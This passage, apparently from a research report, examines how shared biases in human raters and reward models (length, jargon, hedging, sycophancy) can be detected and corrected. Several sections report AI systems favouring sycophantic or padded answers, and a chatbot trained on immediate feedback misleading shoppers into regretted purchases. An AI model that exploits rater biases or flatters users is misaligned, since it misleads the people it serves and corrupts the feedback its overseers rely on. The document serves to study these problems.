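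The fullest comparison of human raters with reward models on matched pairs is by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Each cue had 100 questions. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy, and for vagueness they used mostly human-written questions about language research. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the cue, and then rewrote that version to remove the cue. The two rewrites formed the pair.

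Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid participants from the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the cues, while three of the researchers judged vagueness because judging it required expertise. Four reward models scored the same pairs. The table shows how often people and reward models favoured the version with more of the cue, and how the reward models' rate changed after the repair described below.

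| Cue | People | Reward models | Change after repair, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) |
| Vagueness | much lower than reward models | about 61% | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) |
| List formatting | about the same as reward models | 89.5% | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat lower than people | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) |

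The reward models exceeded people by 26 points on length and 27 on jargon. Across all five cues, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. AI judges went further on sycophancy, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choosing the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time.

With roughly 90 usable pairs per cue, each human figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. That is precise enough to establish a 26-point gap but not a five-point one. Majority-vote rates are also further from 50% than the rates for individual votes. If all the pairs were alike, a majority rate of 33.7% would correspond to about 39% of individual votes.

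These people did not share a bias towards padding or jargon, at least when the rewrites used them heavily. One rewrite turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". Some pairs also differed in more than the cue. For example, the lengthened version of another answer about exercise added advice to train for 30 minutes a day and a claim about the stress hormone cortisol.

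Comparing a reward model's preferences with people's can reveal bias that the model has added, but not bias that its raters share. For example, reward models and people both favoured lists in about nine pairs out of ten, so by this measure the reward models had hardly any bias towards lists. But if people overrate lists and a reward model copies them exactly, the measured gap is zero even though the reward model is biased.

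Even a gap between the reward model's preferences and those of the people who judged the matched pairs doesn't prove that the model added a bias, because those people had not labelled the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response contained jargon, the original labellers preferred that response 54.4% of the time. The jargon may have accompanied better content, or these labellers may have liked jargon more than the people in the experiment did. To find out, an auditor would have to show the matched pairs to the original labellers.

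To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training comparisons in which neither response had the cue, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and left the preference labels unchanged. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, plus some ordinary comparisons for two of the cues, cut the average gap between reward models and people from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed.

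Because the cue always loses in the added pairs, this training can make a reward model overcorrect. On list formatting, where the reward models had matched people, disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, though a change of that size could be due to chance. The human rate served as the target here, which would be wrong for a cue that people themselves overrate.

### Testing reward models against correct answers

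Tasks with known answers provide a standard that doesn't depend on what raters like. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) used such tasks to test five reward models, four recent and one older. For school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length, and then with a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

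The test for overconfidence added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. In the test for sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right. The hedging and sycophancy columns combine four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Correct answer beats wrong one: normal length | Correct answer beats wrong one: padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with user's wrong answer |
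|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The older model scored padded answers so highly that it did well only when the correct answer was the long one. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove a preference for length.

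The accuracy of all five models also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list. Finally, the scores correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, although some reached 0.2 to 0.4. They are weaker evidence of bias than the other results because they come from ordinary responses rather than matched pairs, and some language models may write better answers.

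The researchers could remove the simpler biases without retraining. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and calculates the score from it. To find the part that encodes hedging, the researchers averaged the activations of many hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction p. They then removed whatever part of each activation h lies along that direction,

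h′ = h − (p · h) × p

and calculated the score from h′ instead.

Removing the length direction raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. The penalty for hedging fell to within four points of zero in every model, but position bias shrank in only some models. Removing the length, hedging and position directions together lowered average accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%.

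The method failed for sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is sometimes right and the models' activations did not distinguish those cases from the ones where it is wrong. After the intervention, AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with wrong suggestions on the maths problems more often (88.7%, up from 75.6%). It also accepted correct suggestions much less often on problems it would otherwise have got wrong (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

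The experiments with known answers use correctness as the standard, so they would expose a bias even if every rater shared it. But they test reward models rather than people, mostly on questions with a right answer. An auditor who applies the results to advice or summaries has to assume that the same bias operates there.

### Confident wording and human raters

An early experiment found that people miss more mistakes when an answer is worded confidently. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models answer the same requests under different instructions about tone. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of about 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

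| Instruction to the model | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the group of answers that contained the most. The answers were not matched pairs, because a model told to be cautious also writes shorter answers with fewer claims. Comparing the crowdworkers' reports with a careful check makes up for much of this, because it measures how many errors they missed within each group. However, the researchers did the checking themselves and knew what they expected to find. The models also date from 2023.

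*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes a cleaner design. The researchers start with one neutral answer to each claim and have a language model add either hedges, such as "It is not clear", or assertions, such as "Undoubtedly", without changing the content or level of detail. They then measure how far people's beliefs move after reading one of the versions.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Yet people in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* experiment usually rejected the longer version. Trusting an answer is different from preferring it to a shorter one, so an auditor of preference comparisons needs to measure preference directly.

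### When a tilt counts as bias

When an auditor has declared a cue irrelevant, as with screen order, its value is zero, and any tilt that rewriting errors and chance can't explain is bias. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) treats demographic details in a prompt as irrelevant when they have no bearing on the task. It reports that standard training with a reward model made language models more helpful but also more dependent on those details, partly because the reward model's scores depended on them. Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the task, since a patient's sex, for example, can matter to a diagnosis.

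Hedging can tell the reader something useful, so a tilt against it needs a further argument before it counts as bias. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. By this standard, a tilt against hedging is a bias only when the answer is wrong. Overall, all five reward models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Applying this standard requires knowing which answers are wrong.

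Stated confidence can also be informative, so removing a reward model's sensitivity to it can do harm. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct and incorrect answers and measured the correlation between correctness and the confidence level each reward model preferred. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

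List formatting has no correct answer to check ratings against. People may choose lists nine times out of ten because lists are easier to read, which would be a good reason, or because lists look thorough. Collecting more votes can't show which reason explains the preference. An auditor who wants to call it a bias needs other evidence, such as a test in which people who read the list version correctly answer fewer questions about its content than people who read the version without a list.

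## Asking again under better rating conditions

An auditor who can't say what a cue is worth can still test whether raters keep preferring it when they have more time, better information or relevant training. If their choices shift mostly in one direction, then by the raters' own better-informed judgment, their choices under ordinary conditions contained a shared error. This test applies the second stand-in standard, so it faces the same doubt about whether people have a considered preference to find.

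### How to run the comparison

The auditor shows the same pairs to raters in two conditions, such as two minutes without the source document and ten minutes with it. The auditor assigns raters to conditions at random, because careful raters might otherwise volunteer for the longer task, and the comparison would partly measure differences between people. Asking the same raters twice, first quickly and then slowly, has other problems, because they may get better at the task in between or repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

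Suppose an auditor has 500 pairs, each with a long and a short summary. One hurried rater and one careful rater judge each pair.

| | Careful rater picks long | Careful rater picks short | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried rater picks long | 195 | 130 | 325 |
| Hurried rater picks short | 70 | 105 | 175 |
| Total | 265 | 235 | 500 |

The two raters disagree on 200 pairs. Two hurried raters would often disagree too, but if the conditions made no difference, about 100 of the disagreements would go each way. Instead, they split 130 to 70. The share choosing the long summary falls from 65% to 53%, a drop of 12 points with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 17. In log-odds, the tilt falls from 0.62 to 0.12.

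Changes in random error can also move these figures. Carelessness pushes the split toward 50%, so the tilt might have fallen because spending ten minutes on each pair bored the raters. A tilt might also grow, say from 60% to 70%, only because careful raters see a real difference more clearly. To check for boredom, the auditor can mix in pairs of equal length where one summary plainly contradicts the source. If careful raters catch more of these contradictions while their preference for length shrinks, boredom is a poor explanation for the drop. Random error alone can't turn a majority for long summaries into a majority for short ones.

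### Whether there is a preference to measure

To interpret a changed choice, the auditor needs to know how often choices change for no good reason. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether ratings express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They place ratings on a spectrum from *non-attitudes* to *genuine preferences*. Non-attitudes are answers that people with no opinion give because the task requires one. *Constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind, carry some information but may change with the wording. Genuine preferences stay fairly stable. A fourth category, measurement artefacts, covers faults such as a rater misreading the task.

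They propose four diagnostics: repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the responses, and compare a rater's answers on different items that involve the same value. They estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. These repeats give the auditor a baseline for how often raters change their minds when nothing else has changed.

The researchers tried some of these checks on two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, rather than preference comparisons. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They read the cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts made the same request in different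 words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Such inconsistency matters more when it has a direction, and in PluriHarms the more inconsistent raters were also more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but this probably overstates the effect because the figure seems to combine two sets of flips. In simulations with panels of five, panels of consistent raters gave a different majority label from panels drawn from all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Only the first set, about 11% of prompts, reflects removing inconsistent raters.

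The consistent raters were also not necessarily right. The inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as self-harm, relative to a random selection of that person's ratings, so a rater who distinguishes sharply between mild and severe prompts on the same theme can look inconsistent. The comparison is also between different people rather than between better and worse rating conditions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way improves reward models, and that consistency checks miss raters who misread a criterion in the same way every time.

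### Rating after the consequences

Raters can also wait until they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that people who rate an assistant straight after a conversation have to predict whether its advice will work, and that the assistant's own words influence that prediction. An assistant that exaggerates a product's merits can therefore mislead all its raters in the same direction. Their method shows raters a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

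Two hundred people tried the resulting chatbots in an imaginary shop. One group used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the other used one trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products' hidden features only by asking the chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and participants rated the chatbot again.

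| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

From the first ratings alone, the chatbots would have seemed equally good. The second group also rated twice and barely changed its average, so asking again does not by itself explain the first group's drop of more than a point. This is strong evidence that people's immediate ratings shared an error in favour of the first chatbot. However, the shop had ground truth, because the researchers had decided each product's features. The training feedback also came from an AI judge, since the language model Llama-3.1-70B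 served as both the evaluator and the simulator.

Where no outcome exists, raters depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulator can still help if its errors don't depend on what the assistant told the user, because the assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But those errors can still mislead raters. Suppose someone asks whether to leave a job and start a business, and the simulator overestimates how often new businesses succeed. Raters will see too many successes after the advice to leave, and will overestimate the chance of success too. An auditor could repeat the study with a second simulator built from different data, although both might be wrong in the same way.

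### Experts and lay raters

Researchers cannot assign expertise at random, so comparisons between experts and lay raters always involve different people, but they can still reveal errors that lay raters share. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two AI judges rated both the friend and therapist answers as offering more comfort than the default answers. They also judged that the friend answers endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame more often than the default answers did, and that the therapist answers did so less often than the default.

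Clinically trained raters and lay raters then looked for this kind of endorsement. When both clinically trained raters found it, a majority vote of lay raters detected it only 60% of the time. Lay raters also judged the three versions about equally helpful, so a reward model trained on overall helpfulness ratings would probably learn little about the difference. The AI judges agreed with the clinically trained raters substantially better than the lay raters did. But Chi and colleagues didn't follow what happened to users, so the results don't show that endorsement harmed anyone. Clinical training might also make people too suspicious of agreement.

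Studies of creative writing show how hard it can be to tell which group is mistaken. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes with 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI worked only from prompts, the MFA readers preferred the quality of human writing by about eight to one. General readers chose the AI text 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. If the experts are the standard, general readers share a bias towards AI prose.

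But the experts' preference depended heavily on how developers had prepared the AI. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 82.7% of expert judgements favoured the human text for quality when the AI worked from prompts, but only 37.8% did after the AI was trained further on particular authors' books. Among lay readers, the share fell from 44.0% to 31.1%. The paper suggests that the extra training removed clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. These percentages fit two explanations. The experts may have rightly objected to bad phrases, or they may have used the phrases to identify the AI's work and then marked it down for being AI, which would be a bias of their own.

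Lay readers may also want different things from a story than MFA graduates do. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) explains conflicting judgements of AI stories by sorting readers into types. One type consists mostly of lay readers who value accessible text and rich language. For a product aimed at these readers, replacing their judgements with those of MFA graduates could make the data worse.

### What an assistant adds

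AI assistance is easier to study, because an auditor can give it to some raters and withhold it from others. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid participants judge whether sentences from Google's Gemini models were accurate. Measured against an answer key from high-quality human raters, individual participants were right 75.1% of the time and their majority votes 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, but it was less accurate than the human majority on the 280 of 1,918 sentences where its confidence was low (60.5% compared with 71.3%). Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%.

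The researchers then tested ten forms of assistance, each on a separate group. Raters who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. On the low-confidence sentences, this help raised the accuracy of the combined system to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more directive kinds of help became harmful. An auditor should therefore run assisted and unassisted groups at the same time and repeat the comparison later.

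A shift in raters' choices under assistance is hard to interpret. Suppose raters have a length bias of 0.6 in log-odds and give equal weight to their own judgement and an assistant's verdict. If the assistant's bias is also 0.6, the combined bias stays at 0.6 and the auditor sees no change. If the assistant's bias is −0.6, the two biases cancel. If it is −1.0, the combined bias is −0.2, so the raters now favour shorter responses. The auditor sees only how far the choices moved, and can't tell from that whether the assistant corrected an error or introduced one. An assistant could introduce a bias towards sycophancy, for example, since several AI judges in the matched-pair experiment described earlier chose the sycophantic version far more often than people did.

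Other forms of help leave the verdict to the rater. A *critic* model points out flaws in a response, and in a *debate* two models argue for opposing answers. Jain and colleagues describe earlier results as promising but mixed. OpenAI's CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Debate might reduce a shared bias if one side points out that the other's answer is mostly padding. It wouldn't help if raters share a bias about the arguments themselves, such as trusting whichever side sounds more confident.

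Before raters use an assistant to help them judge advice or summaries, an auditor can plant known errors in its suggestions on tasks with checkable answers and count how many raters accept them. If many do, a shift in their choices on advice or summaries may just reflect the assistant's suggestions.

### Stress during rating

Poor working conditions could also create a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters under sustained strain will favour responses that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. In one of their illustrations, strain affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response in those cases, which raises the overall rate by three points.

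Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows with a rater's exposure to distressing material. Testing it requires rating records that companies don't publish, so their proposed public audit looks for traces in trained models instead. An auditor would collect at least five responses per model to each of 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and borderline safety questions, then measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. If strained raters shaped the model, the pattern should be stronger on distressing prompts than on neutral ones.

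Nobody has yet reported results from this audit. Even a positive result wouldn't show that stress was the cause, because a developer might have deliberately trained a model to comfort distressed users. The planned pilot would compare successive versions of the open model Tulu 3. Because GPT-4o rather than people rated the new preference comparisons for Tulu 3, the pilot could show whether the measurements work, but not whether stress affects human raters.

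A proper test would randomly assign raters to neutral or stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say such a test would need ethical review. If a company's software serves prompts in random order, the company could use its existing records to compare choices on neutral prompts that followed distressing ones with choices on neutral prompts that followed other neutral ones. This comparison would detect the brief effects of upsetting material but not the effects of months of strain.

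### When raters judge answers to their own prompts

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* offers a conjecture about who should rate responses. A rater may favour an agreeable response because it seems kind to the user or because the rater shares the user's belief. If shared belief matters, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Someone who believes a myth and mentions it in a question will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it.

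Having raters judge answers to their own prompts could turn individual biases into a shared one. Suppose half the raters hold one political view, half hold the opposite, and all of them prefer answers that match their own view. If they rate answers to other people's prompts, assigned at random, their preferences favour agreement with the user about as often as disagreement. But if they rate answers to their own prompts, every rater favours agreement with the user, and the reward model learns to reward it.

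The paper doesn't test the conjecture, and the nearest evidence is only suggestive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared datasets and found a clear tendency to prefer the more agreeable response in Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own prompts, and in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests. The tendency was much weaker in Community Alignment, and two other AI graders also found the smallest gap there. But these datasets also differ in topics, responses and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating instructions may have affected how raters saw their role.

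Community Alignment isn't a clean example of independent rating either. *PLURAL* (2026) notes that it contains both ready-made prompts and prompts that participants wrote about something important to them. An auditor could compare the two kinds, but people may want more agreement on personal subjects whether or not they wrote the prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the dataset also has 2,582 prompts rated by at least ten people. These help measure how opinions vary on a prompt, but they test the conjecture only if the prompt's author is among the raters. The cleanest test would have the author and several randomly chosen strangers rate the same responses.

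Strangers may also misunderstand what the author wanted. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), outside annotators labelled the emotions in social media posts, and their agreement with the authors' own labels had a kappa between 0 and 0.45. If authors prefer a sympathetic answer and strangers don't, the authors may be biased or may know better what they needed. A test of the conjecture should therefore start with false factual claims, where the author's needs are less likely to justify an answer that agrees with the claim.

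### When choices move and when they don't

If two conditions produce different choices, at least one of them distorts judgement, but an auditor can't tell which from the difference alone and needs a separate reason to trust one of them. Giving raters the source document is easy to defend, because without it they can't tell whether a summary is faithful. Extra time is harder to defend, because raters can use it to check facts or to think of reasons to keep their first impression. The auditor should write down before the study which condition counts as better and why, so that they aren't tempted to trust whichever one gives the answer they expected.

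Changing several conditions at once makes a shift in preferences harder to explain. In the example of 500 pairs, careful raters had both more time and the source document, so either could have reduced their preference for length. Separating the two effects requires four groups of raters: one with neither, one with only the extra time, one with only the document, and one with both. If only the document matters, paying raters to spend more time would waste money.

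If raters' choices don't change under the new condition, the study may have been too small to detect a change. With 500 pairs and a confidence interval of about five percentage points either way, an auditor could easily miss a three-point shift. The new condition may also have failed to address the cause of the bias. For example, giving raters more time might not change their choices if they treat length as a sign of effort. If a bias persists under every condition an auditor tries, these comparisons can't distinguish it from a real difference in quality.

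## Asking raters to predict each other

Raters may know something about a shared bias that their votes don't show. For example, a rater who recognizes that an answer is padded may still expect most people to choose it. An auditor can collect this knowledge by also asking raters, for each pair, what percentage of the other raters will choose each response. Comparing these forecasts with the votes can expose a mistake that most raters make, provided that some raters notice it and the forecasts are realistic.

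### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people said yes, probably because they knew Philadelphia as a large, historic city in the state. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, presumably because they knew about Harrisburg and guessed that most people didn't. Nearly everyone therefore forecast a high share of yes votes, and the actual share was lower. This made "no" more popular than forecast, or *surprisingly popular*, and the researchers' rule is to choose the surprisingly popular answer.

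The rule doesn't always overturn the majority. Most participants also said, correctly, that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. This time the yes votes exceeded the forecasts, so the rule and the majority gave the same answer.

Two possible worlds illustrate why the rule works. In the real one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 60% of people say it is. In the other, it is the capital and 90% say so. Suppose people know both percentages but not which world they live in. Anyone who is unsure will forecast a figure between 60% and 90%. In the real world, the share of yes votes approaches 60% as more people answer. That is below the forecasts, so "no" is surprisingly popular. "Yes" is surprisingly popular in the other world, where the share approaches 90%. A majority vote can't distinguish the two worlds because most people say yes in both.

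### Why votes and confidence are not enough

The simpler remedy of weighting votes by confidence didn't help with the Philadelphia question, because people on both sides were about equally confident. Prelec and colleagues also prove that no formula based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions that have different right answers but would get the same votes, with the same confidence, from ideal reasoners.

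| | Question like Philadelphia | Question like Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| Share voting yes if yes is right | 95% | 67% |
| Share voting yes if no is right | 67% | 17% |
| Chance that yes is right, before anyone votes | 58% | 33% |
| Actual share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average forecast of the yes share | 81% | 42% |

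A formula that uses only votes and confidence has the same inputs for both questions, so it must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. The forecasts differ because voters know how people would vote in each world. Some preference datasets record whether a rater found one response slightly or much better. This resembles confidence, so it probably can't expose a shared mistake either.

### Tests on questions with known answers

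Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items. Three groups each answered 50 questions about US state capitals, another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions, and dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant. Art professionals and laypeople each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the items where participants also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

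The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. Participants forecast a split between 40:60 and 60:40 on 81% of the general-knowledge items, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. When forecasts are near an even split, the rule can rarely overturn the majority. People who find forecasting too hard may answer 50%, which has the same effect.

The art study comes closest to a shared bias in ratings. Participants knew that most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so they tended to guess low when they were unsure. This is sensible for one person, but a vote counts the same background knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 artwork, the average professional had a 30% chance of guessing above $30,000, while the majority vote did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule classified an artwork as expensive when about 25% of participants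 voted that way, because they had predicted that even fewer would.

### Applying the rule to a preference pair

The same reasoning works for a long and a short response if one of them really is better. Suppose 90% of raters choose the long response when it is better, and 60% choose it when it only looks better. In log-odds these figures are 2.2 and 0.4, which correspond to a shared bias of 1.3 towards length, plus or minus a quality gap of 0.9.

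Suppose also that raters consider both cases equally likely before they read the pair. A rater who picks the long response then forecasts that 78% of the others will pick the long one, and a rater who picks the short response forecasts that 66% will pick the long one. If 60% of raters choose the long response, the average forecast is 73%, and the rule selects the short response. If 90% choose it, the average forecast is 77%, and the rule selects the long one.

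As the section on comparisons showed, a 60% vote alone isn't enough to distinguish quality from bias. The forecasts make that possible here because the raters know how people vote in each case, which means they know the size of their shared bias.

Suppose 70% of raters choose the long response whether or not it is better. Raters who know this will forecast 70%, and the vote will also come out at 70%, so the auditor learns nothing from comparing the two. This would happen with the drug-trial summary described earlier if no rater noticed the missing side effect. The rule works only if votes vary with the truth and raters know how they vary.

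The rule can even create errors if raters are wrong about one another. Suppose 70% choose the long response whether or not it is better, but raters expect 80% to choose it. The short response will then be surprisingly popular in every pair, even when the long one is better. An auditor might mistake the ten-point gap for a correction of length bias when raters have only misjudged each other's tastes.

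The question also needs an answer that evidence can support. Prelec and colleagues suggest that panels could use the rule to judge artistic merit, but their proof only guarantees that the rule selects the answer best supported by the voters' evidence. That answer is a version of the second stand-in standard, the raters' own judgement with better information. Raters can be right or wrong about which response would leave the user better informed, but they may not be able to be right or wrong about which tone they prefer.

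The rule also needs many raters per pair. In the 90/60 example, it selects the long response only if more than 75% of raters choose it. Among pairs where the short response is better, this happens by chance in 34% of cases with five raters and 4% with thirty. MultiPref has only four raters per pair.

To detect a length bias without relabelling each pair, an auditor could pool many pairs. If the long response is better in half of them, as these raters assume, votes and forecasts for it will both average 75%. If it is better in only 20%, votes will average 66% and forecasts 74%. That eight-point gap would suggest that raters overestimate how often the long response is better, though it could also mean that they misjudge each other.

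Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, ask peer reviewers to predict each other's scores, then use the predictions to adjust for "cheap signals" that may raise a paper's score, such as a famous author or a long proof. They prove that the chance of ranking papers wrongly approaches zero as reviewers are added, assuming that reviewers allow for these distortions in their predictions. That assumption fails if reviewers don't realise that long proofs impress other reviewers, just as it would if raters didn't realise that long answers impress other raters.

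### Extending the rule to rankings

Developers sometimes ask raters to rank several responses. Raters can't sensibly forecast the share of votes for every possible order, since even four responses have 24. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021) asked for simpler forecasts, such as which order would be the most common, and then applied the rule to each pair of items separately.

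They recruited 720 people through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to compare countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each of the 60 questions had four items. The votes alone and the forecasts alone were about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining them gave much better results. When people ranked all four items in both their vote and their forecast, the rule outperformed six standard voting methods, even though those methods used three times as many votes. People took longer to make more detailed forecasts but didn't find them noticeably harder.

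The researchers turned forecast rankings into percentages using two constants, which they set using questions with known answers. An auditor without ground truth would have to take these constants from another task. If raters compare only two responses, they can state a percentage directly, so the auditor doesn't need the constants.

In a second experiment in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2024), 432 people helped rank 36 items per subject, seeing only five at a time. The best method applied the rule within each group of five and then merged the results. It recovered the true order significantly better than standard voting, especially for paintings, where expertise matters most. Naming only the best two items, and predicting which two items other people would name, worked about as well as ranking all five.

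A statistical model of these answers suggests why the rule worked. It classed fewer than 20% of participants as experts. The experts' votes were close to the true order but their forecasts were far from it, as expected if they anticipated other people's mistakes. The experiment was somewhat easier than a real audit because the researchers used the true order to choose which items to show together. Both experiments also concerned facts that a few people could know, and there may be no such experts on preferences between responses.

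### Paying people for honest answers

So far, this report has assumed that raters have no reason to lie. In practice, a rater might click without reading, or give the answer she thinks the employer wants. *Peer prediction* is a family of payment schemes that discourage such answers without ground truth, by scoring each person's answers against other people's. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) list aligning AI systems with human preferences among the uses of peer prediction.

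One such scheme is the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004. It pays people for giving a surprisingly popular answer and for forecasting accurately. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score for a person who gives answer k as

score = log(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ × log(fⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share, and fⱼ is this person's own forecast. The first term is positive if the person's answer is more common than people forecast. The second is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise.

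In the 90/60 example, suppose the short response is better, so 60% of raters choose the long one. The first term then gives −0.20 to raters who chose the long response and +0.42 to those who chose the short one. But raters must answer before they know the result of the vote. A rater who thinks the long response is better can expect an average of +0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for choosing the short one. A rater who favours the short response can expect +0.17 for answering honestly and −0.12 for switching. Honest answers have the higher expected score in both cases because a rater's own opinion is evidence that others share it, and people who lack that evidence tend to underestimate how common the opinion is.

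The scheme therefore encourages raters to report their sincere judgments, even mistaken ones. A rater who mistakes padding for thoroughness will earn most, on average, by choosing the padded answer. The payments can reduce careless or insincere ratings, but they don't correct a bias in raters' sincere judgments. The auditor has to correct that bias afterwards by comparing the votes with the forecasts.

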